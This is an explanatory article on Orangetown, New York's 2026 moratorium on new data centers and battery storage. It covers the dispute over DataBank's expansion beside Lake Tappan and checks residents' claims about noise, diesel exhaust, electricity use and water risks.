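# Orangetown, New York's 2026 data center moratorium

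## Orangetown's data centers and the boards that decide on them

Orangetown is a town in Rockland County, New York, on the New Jersey border about 25 miles north of New York City. It has five data centers, and on August 25, 2026, it adopted a six-month moratorium on applications for new ones. A moratorium is a temporary local law that stops a town from accepting or approving certain applications while it studies the matter and writes rules. The Town Board, the town's elected lawmaking body, had voted unanimously at a crowded meeting on June 9 to hire a consultant to draft it. As Gillis (2026) reported in *Orangetown Board approves moratorium on new data center applications*, the moratorium also covers battery energy storage systems, which are installations of large batteries that store electricity from the grid.

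The law does not apply to DataBank's project, though dozens of people at the June meeting had begged the board to include it, according to Traster in *Town of Orangetown Hires Consultant To Study Data Center Moratorium*. DataBank, a Dallas company that rents out data center space, had already applied to put up a second building on its property beside Lake Tappan, a drinking-water reservoir. Some residents thought a moratorium that left out DataBank was just for show. Teresa Kenny, the town supervisor, who leads the Town Board, answered that other companies also wanted to come to Orangetown, as quoted in WAMC's *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium* (2026).

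### The town, the lake and the state line

Most of the dispute concerns Orangeburg, one of Orangetown's hamlets. A hamlet in New York has no government of its own, so the town's boards decide what companies may build there. Lake Tappan straddles the state line nearby. Garvey (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Proposed in Orangetown*, called the lake an essential reservoir for much of the lower Hudson Valley and North Jersey.

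A homeowner in Old Tappan, New Jersey, across the state line, told WAMC that the expansion would abut his land. DataBank has told the town that the new building would stand 300 feet from the nearest residence and 250 feet from the lake. A member of the public disputed those distances at a hearing in July 2026, as Traster noted in *A Positive SEQRA Declaration On DataBank's Expansion Plans In Orangeburg*. DataBank's earlier site drawings (2025) put the nearest New Jersey house at about 312 feet and the shoreline at about 271, so if the drawings are right, the company seems to have rounded the distances down. Some of the people closest to the project live in New Jersey, so they can speak at Orangetown's hearings, as many have, but cannot vote for its Town Board.

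### What a data center needs

A data center is a building full of computers that people use remotely. When the developer 1547 Critical Systems Realty opened one in Orangeburg in 2015, its director told Mid Hudson News that a Netflix film or a text message probably passes through a data center on its way to a phone (*Commercial cloud facility formally opens*, 2015). Some companies run data centers for their own use. Others, including DataBank, rent space and power to tenants, which the trade calls colocation.

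The computers run day and night, so they need a steady supply of electricity. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to run constantly too. Because even a short power cut can take down a bank's or a hospital's systems, operators keep backup generators on site, usually diesel, and start them regularly to test them. DataBank (2025) guarantees its customers 100 percent uptime, which no operator could do on grid power alone. The computers, cooling equipment and generators cause much of what the neighbors object to, including the noise, the exhaust and the load on the grid.

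The data center industry measures its buildings by electricity as much as by floor area. A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount used in an hour at that rate. Operators often quote "critical" megawatts, the power available to the computers alone. A building's total demand is higher because cooling the computers also takes power.

### How Orangetown came to have five

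Kenny says the companies are interested because the infrastructure is already there. The history of Corporate Drive, a road in Orangeburg, supports this. Verizon, the telephone company, once owned two large properties on the road, and both now hold data centers. One of them adjoins a utility substation with underground high-voltage lines, which could supply the property with up to 40 megawatts, according to Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication. The property is also about 12 miles from the New York Stock Exchange's trading hub in Mahwah, New Jersey, and financial firms pay to be close to trading hubs.

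That property became the Bloomberg data center, which local accounts treat as the first of the five. Kenny and Garvey both date it to 2009, the year a New Jersey developer, Russo Development, bought the land from Verizon. Bloomberg, the financial data company, did not sign its lease until May 2013, for a 131,805-square-foot building due to open in mid-2014, as reported in RealEstateRama's *Bloomberg Signs Lease for New Build-to-Suit Data Center* (2013). That same week the town approved an amended site plan for the address, 155 Corporate Drive, according to the minutes in the Town of Orangetown Planning Board's *Meeting* (2013). An amendment implies an earlier approval, so 2009 may well be right for the site, though it is too early for Bloomberg's building. The year matters because the town says data centers are allowed in this zoning district based on a building inspector's decision from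 around 2009, which residents now dispute.

Andy Stewart, then Orangetown's supervisor, said Bloomberg's choice of the town showed it was "back on track", and the county's industrial development agency backed a partial tax abatement. GlobeSt's *Rockland IDA approves incentives for Bloomberg data center* (2013) put the total investment at $845.6 million, most of it Bloomberg's own spending over 15 years.

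The 1547 data center followed in May 2015, at 1 Ramland Road. It has 232,000 square feet and grew slowly at first, supporting 3.7 megawatts of computers when its present owners acquired it in 2021. Harrison Street (2026), the investment firm that co-owns it, announced that by April 2026 it supported about 18 megawatts and had no space left to lease. The firm also described the site as "pre-approved" for another building of 230,000 square feet, with a 60-megawatt substation. DataBank, which also plans a second building, has drawn nearly all of the protest.

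In March 2017 the Town Board adopted a new table of permitted uses for a district at the Rockland Psychiatric Center. "Data center" is the first use listed in the Town of Orangetown's *Table of General Use Regulations* (2017). Eight weeks later, JPMorgan Chase's data center, planned for 61 acres there under the code name "Project Sycamore", won preliminary approval. Two residents spoke at the hearing, mainly about asbestos from the demolition of old buildings. The plans called for piping the site's stormwater toward Lake Tappan. The board's drainage consultant asked for a detailed route, but the Town of Orangetown Planning Board's *Meeting of May 24, 2017* (2017) records no public objection to the piping. Final approval came on June 28, five weeks after the first hearing.

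The bank's name appears in the Town of Orangetown Planning Board's *Meeting of June 12, 2019* (2019). Construction was under way by then, and a neighbor complained that the vibration had knocked over lamps in her house. The center was running by May 2025, when the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation proposed to let JPMorgan add eight more generators (*JP Morgan Chase Bank for Orangetown Data Center, Orangeburg NY*, 2025).

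DataBank's first building, which opened in 2025, brings the count to four. Garvey and Traster both count five but don't name them, so it is unclear which is the fifth. It is very unlikely to be the 225,000-square-foot data center that Verizon used to run on DataBank's land, which Westfair Online mentioned in 2021, because DataBank bought the site intending to demolish what stood there.

### DataBank on Corporate Drive

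DataBank's property is 34 acres at 2000 Corporate Drive. Verizon sold it in 2017 to SKAE Group, a professional services firm, for $18.25 million. Westfair Online found in county records that SKAE sold it in September 2021 for $23 million to a company that shares DataBank's address. The purchase came with a utility-owned substation able to deliver up to 45 megawatts. DataBank planned a 200,000-square-foot center and said from the outset that the land had room for more, including another substation, according to Hardy's *DataBank plans data center campus in New York City metro area*.

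The project was on the Planning Board's agenda by July 2022. Neighbors raised concerns about noise, the loss of trees and the legal basis for an emergency access road. One of them, Dave Rosen, asked the board to keep any reference to a second phase out of its review, because people might later read it as "an implicit approval". Four years later, Rosen was leading the NY/NJ Data Center Crisis Coalition, the residents' group that fought the second phase.

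The first building opened in May 2025, although accounts of the date are confusing. DataBank held a dedication ceremony on May 9, 2024, but the building was still under construction, and DataBank (2024) expected it to open early the next year. On May 22, 2025, DataBank announced that the center was open, "fully operational" and nearly full. A May 2025 opening also fits Traster's two descriptions from the summer of 2026, one of a ribbon cutting "in May" and the other of an opening "last year".

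This building is Phase I, or LGA3 in company documents. Local reports give its size as 145,000 square feet, well below the 200,000 that DataBank first announced. DataBank describes the building's use somewhat differently to different audiences. The 2025 announcement presented it as a hub for artificial intelligence and named CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, as a customer. In August 2026, as protests continued, a DataBank vice president gave the local television station News 12 (2026) a tour and said that much of the opposition to data centers "is really a fear of AI". The station described a building that serves healthcare and banking. Both accounts can be true of a building with several tenants, but residents who connect it with AI can cite DataBank's own publicity.

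Phase II, or LGA4, is the building in dispute. DataBank first designed it as a mirror image of Phase I, with 145,000 square feet and a new substation. In March 2026 it presented a smaller version, with 77,862 square feet and no new substation, at a standing-room-only Planning Board meeting. The company says the existing substation can serve both buildings. The Rockland County Business Journal's *Real Estate Roundup* reported that about 120 residents came and that the changes did not win them over. DataBank has since said that it cut the expansion in half. That is roughly true of floor area, which fell by 46 percent, but floor area is a poor guide to how much electricity a data center uses or how many generators it needs.

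### Which board decides what

The Town Board writes the zoning code, which sets out what owners may build in each district, and only it can adopt a moratorium. The board used its zoning power to adopt the 2017 table that opened the psychiatric center's grounds to data centers. DataBank's land is in a different district, the Light Industrial-Office (LIO) zone, whose rules do not mention data centers. The town's comprehensive plan raised the idea of listing them there as a conditional use, meaning one that an owner may build only if it meets extra conditions, but the Town Board has not acted on the idea.

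The appointed Planning Board rules on individual projects, mainly by reviewing site plans, drawings that show where the building, roads, drainage, lighting and planting would go. The board can approve a plan, refuse it or attach conditions, which can be extensive. Its preliminary decision on Project Sycamore ran to 20 pages. Kenny has maintained throughout that the Town Board may not interfere in a site plan review. Opponents of Phase II reply that changing the law is not interference.

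Rockland County has a smaller role. The town refers certain projects, such as those near a state highway, to the county planning department, which sends back comments. The Planning Board often adopts these as conditions of approval, and it needs a majority plus one vote to reject one. It sometimes does so over small matters. In June 2019, for example, it overrode the county's request for a lighting plan at a bank on Route 303 because the lights were already there. The county's demands for Phase II are larger. In a letter of March 20, 2026, it said that DataBank must generate some of its own energy on site and install batteries, and the company replied that it had no plans for a battery system. The county cannot veto the project, but the Planning Board would need the extra vote to approve it without those measures.

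Before the Planning Board can approve a site plan, it must weigh the project's environmental effects under the State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA), which applies to public bodies. The board first decides whether the project may do significant environmental harm. If it finds that the project will not, it issues a negative declaration and can go straight to the site plan, as it did with Project Sycamore. If it finds that the project may, it issues a positive declaration, which makes an environmental impact statement (EIS) compulsory. An EIS is a full study of the project's effects, the alternatives to it and ways to reduce the damage. The applicant prepares it, and the public can comment on what it should cover and later on the draft.

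The Planning Board hired AKRF, a planning consultancy in White Plains, to review DataBank's environmental documents, and in June 2026 the Town Board hired the same firm to draft the moratorium. On July 8, between the Town Board's two votes, the Planning Board issued a positive declaration for Phase II. When the moratorium passed in August, the expansion was still before the Planning Board and still needed an environmental study, which Gillis reported could take six months to a year.

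## The June 9 meeting and the vote to study a moratorium

Before June 2026, opponents of Phase II had taken their case mainly to the Planning Board. Many spoke against the project at a crowded session on March 25. They expected another chance on May 27, but the board canceled that meeting at DataBank's request and moved the application to July 8. Protesters still came to Town Hall on May 27, chanting "We can't drink data" and calling for a moratorium on future growth, as Hopwood (2026) reported in *Orangetown data center expansion sparks protest over environment and AI*. Only the Town Board could enact a moratorium, and it met on June 9.

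### Who came and what they asked for

Residents of New York and New Jersey filled the room. It was an ordinary board meeting, not the formal public hearing the town must hold before adopting a local law. The residents applauded the board for considering a moratorium, according to Traster, and then dozens of them asked the board to extend it to DataBank.

The best-organized group at the meeting was the NY/NJ Data Center Crisis Coalition, which has members in both states. Its leader, David Rosen of Old Tappan, New Jersey, called a moratorium "leadership" rather than overreach. He told the Town Board that state law made zoning the board's responsibility, so it could not leave DataBank to the Planning Board.

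*Stop the Orangeburg DataBank Expansion!*, an online letter campaign by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, presses the Planning Board to reject the application. The letters also go to the county executive and two state legislators, but not to the Town Board. Food & Water Watch helped lead the protests against the expansion. Local reports of the June 9 meeting don't mention the group, although its members may well have been there.

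To reject DataBank's site plan, the Planning Board would need reasons that apply to that plan. A moratorium that covered DataBank would stop the application, at least temporarily, without anyone having to prove that the building would do harm. This helps explain why the coalition wanted one so badly, and why people who had just applauded the board went home disappointed.

Chris Kielbiowski of Orangeburg said that leaving DataBank out was "managing the optics". Betsy Longendorfer, a retired electrical engineer from Northvale, New Jersey, argued that surging demand for power would raise everyone's bills. A Bergen County resident whom Garvey identifies as Ms. Fan played a recording, made in her home, of noise from the Bloomberg data center, and Kenny asked her to send it in. A moratorium on new applications would not reduce noise from an existing building, so Fan's complaint was about how the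 town enforces its current rules.

Traster and Garvey name four residents, of whom only Kielbiowski lives in Orangetown. That probably reflects which speakers the reporters chose to name more than who attended, since Garvey also saw other Orangeburg residents there.

### What the board voted for

The board did not adopt a moratorium on June 9. It voted unanimously to pay AKRF $31,000 for three pieces of work:

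- **A draft law.** AKRF would write "a proposed moratorium local law" for the board to consider.
- **A memorandum.** This would analyze the land use and environmental concerns that data centers raise.
- **Zoning amendments.** AKRF would prepare changes to the text of the zoning code and to the zoning map, which shows where each set of rules applies.

The zoning amendments matter most in the long run because they would outlast the moratorium. Data centers in the LIO zone still depend on the building inspector's decision from around 2009, which Rosen has asked to see. "Zoning decisions in New York must be in writing," he said. "None has been produced." New zoning text could settle the question for later applicants by allowing data centers in the zone, with or without conditions, or by prohibiting them.

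News reports differed somewhat on how far the board had gone. Traster wrote that the town had hired a consultant to study the logistics of a moratorium. The realtors' publication Real Estate In-Depth, in *Orangetown Considers Data Center Moratorium as Demand for AI Infrastructure Grows* (2026), described the job as evaluating whether a moratorium was feasible. The contract wording Traster quotes goes further than either. The board had asked for a law it could vote on, though it was not obliged to pass one.

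Kenny said the town would have to hold a public hearing, but the board set no date. The quoted wording covers only data centers, so the battery storage systems in the August law must have been added later. Garvey reported that the moratorium would apply only to proposals that arrived after it took effect. On that basis, a company that filed plans during the summer might have avoided it, as DataBank did.

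### Kenny's reasons and DataBank's reply

Explaining the vote, Kenny said the town was thrilled when Bloomberg chose Orangeburg in 2009. "Fast forward, it's time to take a step back and undertake a thorough evaluation," she said. A moratorium would give the town time to learn about data centers and write a law for future ones. Hopwood (2026) reported in *Data center fight grows in Orangetown as moratoriums loom* that Kenny also told News 12 the town was trying to respond to fast-changing public concerns.

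The contrast is fair, but the town kept welcoming data centers long after 2009. In 2017, the year the Town Board opened the psychiatric center's grounds to data centers, the town sold JPMorgan Chase the land for its building, according to the Town of Orangetown's *02.24.2026 RTBM Final Agenda* (2026). A full evaluation would have been more useful before that sale than nine years after it. Kenny seems to have been learning as she went. In August she told WAMC that the reason companies were drawn to Orangetown, its existing infrastructure, was "all new to me".

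On DataBank, Kenny still maintained that the Town Board could not interfere. She said she had faith in the Planning Board and urged the audience to attend its meeting too. The Town of Orangetown's website lists her as the Planning Board's liaison, but not as one of its members.

In a News 12 interview separate from the meeting, DataBank's chief executive, Raul Martynek, said that data centers support modern life and bring in a great deal of tax revenue. "The data center industry is being singled out," he said.

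He was right in one sense, because the contract concerned only data centers, even though the Planning Board had plans for a FedEx Ground expansion on its agenda that same winter. But there is a reason to treat the two differently, since the LIO zone's rules provide for warehousing and distribution, while an inspector's decision that residents say they have never seen allowed data centers. To fill a gap in its code, a town has to single out whatever the code omits. The complaint would be stronger if the town used the pause only to keep data centers out and never wrote the missing rules.

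### Whether to pause, study or leave the rules alone

The board could not have adopted a moratorium that night because it had no draft and had held no hearing. To act quickly, it would have had to set a hearing date and ask the town attorney to draft a short law. Its alternatives were to study the issue first or leave the rules unchanged and let the Planning Board judge each project.

Other New York town boards have moved quickly. Lysander, near Syracuse, faced a proposal for a multibillion-dollar data center. On April 16, 2026, its board authorized the town attorney to draft a moratorium, according to *New York Moratoria*, an online tracker of such laws. Three weeks later, on May 7, the board unanimously passed a six-month pause in front of more than 350 residents, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*.

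York, a small town in western New York, already had a proposed 12-month moratorium on its agenda on the evening of June 9 (*York Town Board Meeting*, 2026), and it held a hearing on July 14 (*Public Hearing*, 2026). Brookhaven, on Long Island, set a July hearing on an 18-month pause at the same meeting where residents raised the issue, and its spokesman told Newsday that the board could vote the night of the hearing. Orangetown took eleven weeks from hiring AKRF to passing its law.

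The main argument for passing a moratorium quickly is that developers can use any delay to get projects approved first. Cleveland officials wanted a moratorium while they rewrote an outdated zoning code, but it was unclear whether they could pass it before new projects won approval under the old code, according to NEOtrans' *Cleveland's proposed Data Center moratorium in a race against time, technology*. Orangetown had reason to worry about the same thing, since Kenny later said other data center companies wanted to come. Announcing a moratorium in June and passing it in August gives those companies the summer to seek approval.

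Pausing first also has a drawback, because the moratorium starts to run out before the town has learned anything. The Town of Lysander's advisory committee was drawing up a list of concerns on July 10, two months into the town's six-month moratorium, according to papers posted on its *Data Center Information* page. A longer pause eases this problem but costs the businesses it holds up more. Alexander, another town in western New York, proposed nine months to write its data center code, according to the Town of Alexander's *Adopting Local Law 2 of 2026 Imposing a Nine Month Moratorium* (2026).

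There is also a legal reason to do the study properly. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires a government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and even a temporary ban on a land use could in theory count as a taking. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* explains that courts decide this case by case. A town with a planner's memorandum and a contract for new zoning can presumably show more easily that its pause has a purpose.

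*Data Centers in New York*, a commentary by the law firm Cuddy & Feder, counted at least 20 New York communities with active moratoria and called the moratorium an "extraordinary planning tool often weaponized for the wrong reasons". The firm accepts that a town may use a moratorium to pause development while it studies and changes its zoning. Orangetown's contract seems to meet that standard, since it paired the moratorium with zoning amendments from the start.

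The case for doing nothing was stronger than the mood of the room suggested. It would have cost the town nothing, and the Planning Board could already demand a full environmental study, a power it used against DataBank a month later. Doing nothing would also have avoided a quarrel with an industry that brings investment and taxes. Developers race to get their buildings running, so for them a moratorium "might as well be a ban", according to a view quoted in CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. The Town Board could also have waited to see whether Governor Kathy Hochul would sign the statewide pause on large data centers that the Legislature had just passed.

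Doing nothing was a problem because the Planning Board can't decide which districts data centers belong in. The Town Board had left that question unanswered since the comprehensive plan raised it, and more companies were apparently on the way.

There were good arguments for both a pause and a study, but it is harder to see why the pause had to wait for the consultant. Lysander's attorney produced a law in three weeks, and the town's committee studied the issue afterward. Orangetown could have passed a short moratorium by mid-July and given AKRF the whole summer for the memorandum and the zoning. The board may have reasonably wanted a planning firm's help with a law that developers might challenge, but neither Traster nor Garvey reports anyone giving that reason.

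### One consultant for two boards

When the Town Board hired AKRF, the consultancy was already reviewing DataBank's environmental documents for the Planning Board. From June 9, it was advising the Planning Board on whether a particular data center might do significant harm while helping the Town Board write restrictions on data centers in general.

Neither Traster nor Garvey reports anyone objecting to this arrangement or defending it. It had practical advantages, since AKRF had already spent time on the subject and both of its clients were boards of the same town. But DataBank could reasonably ask whether a firm paid to draft a moratorium on its industry would judge its application impartially. Residents could worry that a firm used to working through one developer's plans would write rules to fit them.

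The next Planning Board meeting, on July 8, gave some evidence against the residents' worry that AKRF would go easy on the applicant. The firm's planner told the board, "We are still concerned about energy use, air quality and noise." Traster, who described the firm as independent, thought its findings finally swayed the board toward a full environmental study. This doesn't answer the question DataBank might have asked, but the company's lawyer, Lino Sciaretta, seems not to have asked it. He reportedly complained that night about misinformation on social media, which he called "off the charts".

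## Checking the claims about noise, exhaust, electricity, water and tax revenue

Local reports don't mention which claims Sciaretta considered misinformation, but the residents' main complaints and several of DataBank's answers are specific enough to check. Some can be settled with arithmetic, but others need measurements that neither the town nor the company has published. DataBank's environmental study could supply many of these measurements, but News 12 reported that the company had not submitted it by early August.

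### Noise

The most detailed noise complaint concerns the Bloomberg data center, not DataBank. Fan told the Town Board on June 9 that its noise typically exceeds 75 to 80 decibels, according to Garvey. She said it lasts eight hours a day on Thursdays and Saturdays, starting at 7:30 a.m. A town inspector came to check on a Tuesday, when the site was quiet. The regular timetable suggests scheduled work such as generator tests, since cooling equipment would run every day. Garvey's report includes no reply from Bloomberg.

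An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Two equal sources together are only 3 decibels louder than one, and 21 are about 13 decibels louder. Doubling the distance from a small source, such as a single generator, lowers the level by about 6 decibels. If a generator measured 75 decibels from 25 feet away, it would measure about 53 at 300 feet. At that distance, 21 of them running together would measure about 67, a little louder than conversation. DataBank's generators may be louder or quieter than this example.

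Fan's figures are therefore high for a neighbor's home, especially if she measured indoors. The Town of Warwick's *US Lumber noise assessment* (2025), from a dispute in another New York town, cites state guidance that a house cuts outside noise by up to 15 decibels with the windows closed and by 5 with them open. If Fan measured 75 to 80 decibels indoors with the windows closed, the level outside could have been 90 to 95, about what a person pushing a gas lawn mower hears. That seems unlikely for a data center on a neighboring property. She may have measured outdoors, or with a phone that read too high. The recording she played can't be used to check the level because its volume depends on the speaker, but it could help an engineer identify the machine.

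Orangetown has two sets of noise limits. The general limits, in a law that the Town of Orangetown (1981) adopted and amended in 2018, are 80 decibels from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. and 50 decibels from 11 p.m. to 8 a.m. They apply at any point on or beyond the property line of the source. The two periods overlap from 7 to 8 a.m., perhaps through a drafting mistake. Fan says the noise starts at 7:30 a.m. A level of 75 decibels would be legal for most of the day, but until 8 a.m. it would exceed the nighttime limit by 25 decibels.

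The law also bans any sound that would disturb a reasonable person, whatever its level. It exempts generators during emergencies but not during routine tests. The maximum fine is $250, but a court can order a repeat offender to stop.

Orangetown's zoning code is much stricter. It limits noise from businesses in the industrial zones, measured at the boundary of the nearest residential district. Each of eight frequency bands has its own limit, ranging at night from 69 decibels for the lowest band to 28 for the highest. The limits are 5 decibels higher for noise that occurs only in the daytime and 5 lower for a hum. Even with the daytime allowance, a sound that reached all eight limits would total only about 74 decibels, so a daytime noise of 75 at that boundary would have to exceed at least one of them. If Fan's figures are accurate at that boundary, Bloomberg is violating the zoning code even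 during hours when the noise law permits the sound.

The code also requires inspectors to take readings on at least three nonconsecutive days and from at least three points, and it lets them make a business run its equipment at full power while they measure. Fan describes a single visit on a quiet Tuesday, which would fall well short of this, but no other account of the inspection is public and the town may have done more. A good test would include a Thursday and a Saturday and start before 7:30 to record the background noise first. The inspectors would need Bloomberg's log of which machines were running and a calibrated meter that measures each frequency band separately. Because Fan lives in New Jersey, they should also measure on the New York side, where the town's authority is clear.

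The town can also require the company to monitor its own noise. After written notice of a complaint, an operator has 10 business days to submit a monitoring plan. If the noise then proves too loud, the operator must shut off the source until it complies. Neither Garvey nor Traster reports whether the town has sent Bloomberg such a notice.

Bloomberg's noise is weak evidence of how loud Phase II would be because the equipment may be quite different. News 12's *Crowds pack Orangetown Town Hall* (2026) reports that Rosen, whose property borders DataBank's campus, is worried about generators that the company proposes "to put behind my property". DataBank promises a 100-foot buffer of vegetation to reduce the noise, but trees block views much better than sound, so the buffer may reduce the noise by only a few decibels unless the planting is dense. The best available evidence is Phase I next door,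 which is already running and whose generators the town could measure during their regular tests.

### Exhaust

DataBank's generators burn diesel, which the company stores on site. Traster reported that each of the 21 generators "at the site" could run up to 148 hours a year, a total of 3,108 engine-hours. They would run essentially one at a time during tests, but all together in a power cut.

Traster's wording suggests that the 21 generators serve both buildings, but Rosen told the Planning Board that DataBank wanted 21 for Phase II alone. If Rosen is right, Phase I's generators would be in addition to those 21.

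The power figures make it more likely that the 21 generators serve both buildings than Phase II alone. Cleanview, a service that tracks energy and data center projects, lists a capacity of 28 MW for Phase I and 14 MW for Phase II. Each generator would need to supply 2 MW if the 21 served both buildings, but only about 0.7 MW if they served Phase II alone, which is small for a new data center. The eight generators that JPMorgan sought to add in Orangeburg in 2025 have 3,676 horsepower each, or about 2.7 MW of engine power, according to the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation. If DataBank divided its 21 generators in proportion to capacity, Phase II would have seven and add up to 1,036 engine-hours a year. An equipment list would show how many generators serve each phase.

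The 148 hours are almost certainly a maximum, not a testing schedule. Testing 21 generators one at a time for 148 hours each would take 60 hours a week, far more than any operator needs. The limit, equal to about six days of continuous running, more likely covers tests and outages combined.

Air permits often cap generator hours to keep a site's yearly emissions below a legal threshold. But Traster doesn't mention a permit, so the 148 hours may be an enforceable cap or just an assumption in DataBank's calculations. Residents should find out which, because an assumption would not oblige the company to stop at 148 hours.

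Engine-hours also measure only how long the engines run, while the amount of pollution depends on their size, how hard they run and what equipment cleans the exhaust. The Town of Orangetown's *Full Environmental Assessment Form* (2022), a standard state form included in DataBank's 2022 application, requires applicants to list their sources of emissions and state whether any needs an air permit. It also has blanks for the yearly tonnage of carbon dioxide, several other greenhouse gases and hazardous air pollutants, but none for soot or nitrogen oxides, the diesel pollutants that matter most to people living nearby. Residents can look for those numbers in the air permit application.

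JPMorgan's permit gives DataBank some support, because state regulators concluded in 2025 that JPMorgan's eight large generators in the same hamlet would have no significant effect on the environment. But their notice covers only JPMorgan's project, not the combined exhaust of several data centers. Rosen told the Planning Board that SEQRA requires it to weigh the cumulative impact of DataBank's new generators. He was talking about noise in a neighborhood "already coping with unacceptable sound levels", as quoted by Traster, but the same reasoning would apply to exhaust.

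A computer model of how the exhaust spreads could estimate how much pollution the new generators would add. It would need to include the existing generators and estimate total pollution at the nearest homes, both on an ordinary test day and during an outage. Air monitors at the fence during Phase I's tests would then show whether the model was right. The zoning code's limit on visible smoke doesn't help much, because most of the harmful particles in diesel exhaust are too small to see.

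### Electricity

DataBank estimates that Phase I will use 214,445 MWh a year and Phase II 107,222. Together they would draw an average of 36.7 MW over the 8,760 hours in a year.

| | Phase I | Phase II | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated yearly use (MWh) | 214,445 | 107,222 | 321,667 |
| Average demand (MW) | 24.5 | 12.2 | 36.7 |
| Capacity listed by Cleanview (MW) | 28 | 14 | 42 |
| Equivalent homes, at average New York use | 29,800 | 14,900 | 44,700 |
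| Equivalent homes, at average US use | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

DataBank probably calculated both estimates by multiplying each building's capacity by the same assumed load. Phase II's estimate is half of Phase I's to within one megawatt-hour, and both equal 87 percent of the capacity that Cleanview lists. The company has little choice but to estimate for Phase II, but Phase I opened nearly full in May 2025, so it should have more than a year of electricity bills for that building, which would be better evidence than the estimate.

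In June Traster called Phase I a 20-megawatt facility, which seems to contradict an average draw of 24.5 MW. A building limited to 20 MW would use at most 175,200 MWh a year. Most likely, 20 MW is only the critical power. If the computers drew all of that, and cooling and electrical losses took another 4.5 MW, the building would average 24.5 MW. The 28 MW would then be the most the whole building can draw, perhaps on a hot afternoon. DataBank could clear this up by publishing both the critical power and the maximum draw, which may also matter for state rules that depend on megawatts.

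Opponents say the data center would use as much power as 35,000 households, which works out to 9.2 MWh per home a year. Longendorfer, the retired engineer from Northvale, calculated a similar total of about 34,000 homes from a combined 40 MW. She said residents could not get the 40 MW figure until DataBank revised its filing on June 29.

The number of homes depends on whether the comparison uses the American or the New York average. Food & Water Watch has equated 300 million MWh with the use of 28 million American households, as quoted in Yonkers Times' *50+ New York Groups Call for Moratorium on New Data Centers*. That is about 10.7 MWh per household, which would lower the DataBank total to 30,000 homes. New York homes use less, roughly 600 kilowatt-hours a month or 7.2 MWh a year, so the same electricity would supply about 45,000 of them, and the opponents' number is too low for New York.

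However, Phase I accounts for two-thirds of that electricity and will keep running whatever the Planning Board decides. The relevant figure for the decision is Phase II's use. It would use as much electricity as about 15,000 New York homes, which is still a great deal for one building.

Food & Water Watch also warns that the campus could use up to 45 MW. This figure matches the most that the existing substation can deliver, so it is an upper limit rather than a forecast. That limit helps explain why DataBank changed its plan. The two buildings now have a combined capacity of 42 MW, just under the limit. A second building the size of the first would have brought the total to 56 MW and required another substation. DataBank seems to have halved the expansion's electricity use along with its size, which supports Hopwood's report in May that the company had lowered the project's wattage.

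The effect on household bills is much harder to establish. At the July 8 meeting, Longendorfer asked what extra rate Orange & Rockland, the local electric utility, would charge residents, but Traster reports no answer.

An electricity bill has two main parts. The first is the electricity itself, which utilities buy in a wholesale market. Longendorfer correctly told the Town Board that prices there rise when demand grows faster than supply, but one building has little effect on a market this large. New York uses roughly 150 million MWh a year, and Phase II would add less than 0.1%. The effect on a household's bill would be too small to notice. Many new data centers together could raise prices noticeably, which is a better argument for state policy than for rejecting one site plan.

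The second part of the bill pays for delivery through wires and substations. Other customers will pay more if Orange & Rockland has to strengthen its lines for DataBank and spreads the cost over everyone. But if the existing lines are adequate, DataBank's payments will help cover fixed costs and could hold rates down. DataBank's promise to use the existing substation makes the second outcome more likely, though the lines that feed the substation might still need work.

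Discounts complicate this, because Orange & Rockland offered new and expanding business customers 20 percent off normal delivery rates, according to 1547 Critical Systems Realty's blog post *Orangeburg is the new green*. The post is undated and discusses Bloomberg, so the discount may have ended, and it is unclear whether DataBank ever received it. To answer Longendorfer's question, the utility would have to publish its study of the new load, with the cost of any upgrades, who pays for them and the delivery rate DataBank would get.

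### Water

Residents worry that Phase II will use too much water and that the building will pollute Lake Tappan. DataBank's best-known answer, closed-loop cooling, addresses only the worry about water use.

In a closed loop, the same water circulates to carry heat away from the computers. Many other data centers cool by evaporation, which constantly uses up water. DataBank also says that Veolia, the water company, has enough supply for the expansion and that none of the water will come from the lake. If all this is right, the "egregious water consumption" that protesters cited in July is probably their weakest objection.

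Still, DataBank should give a figure for its water use. Some buildings have a closed loop indoors but release the heat outdoors by evaporation, so the phrase "closed loop" alone does not guarantee low use. The state form requires applicants to estimate their daily water demand in gallons, and a year of Phase I's water bills would show whether the estimate for Phase II was realistic. Veolia's assurance, which has reached the public through DataBank, would also be more convincing as a letter stating the amount and the conditions.

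Pollution is the more serious concern. Peggy Kurtz of the Rockland Sierra Club, an environmental group, said it "defies common sense" to put backup fuel tanks and electrical equipment beside a public reservoir. She warned of leaking tanks and electrical fires, as quoted in Food & Water Watch's *Orangetown Planning Board Requires Environmental Impact Study for Data Center Expansion* (2026), and noted that the town had recently finished a state-funded study on protecting its water sources. Neighbors were already raising concerns about fire by July 2025, according to the Rockland County Business Journal.

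DataBank replies that the project will not affect streams or wetlands and needs no permits from the state environmental department to build there. That mostly addresses construction, and a site built away from wetlands could still spill fuel. Closed-loop cooling doesn't help with a fuel spill either, and it adds a small risk of its own if the circulating water contains chemicals, which activists have also worried about.

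The risk of a spill depends on how much diesel DataBank stores, the type of tanks it uses and where a leak would flow. The state form requires the amount from any applicant planning to store more than 1,100 gallons of petroleum. Double-walled tanks with leak alarms, on a paved area that drains to a sealed basin, would pose a modest risk. The risk would be much larger with older or simpler tanks on ground that slopes toward the lake. The zoning code already bans discharges that could contaminate a water supply, but the ban wouldn't undo the damage from a spill.

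Ordinary rain can also carry pollutants into the lake. DataBank says that 57.5 percent of the site would stay undeveloped and able to absorb water. If that refers to the whole 34-acre property, about 14 acres would be roofs and pavement, and one inch of rain on them would produce roughly 390,000 gallons of runoff. The drainage system would have to hold and clean this water before releasing it. It would also need valves to stop the flow after a fuel spill or a fire, because water from fire hoses can wash burned material and chemicals off the site.

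The disputed distances make little difference to the noise or the risk from a spill. DataBank's rounded distances to the lake and the nearest house are within about 20 feet of those on its own drawings. Another 12 feet between a generator and a house would reduce the noise by about a third of a decibel, an unnoticeable amount. Another 21 feet to the shore would hardly slow a spill running downhill.

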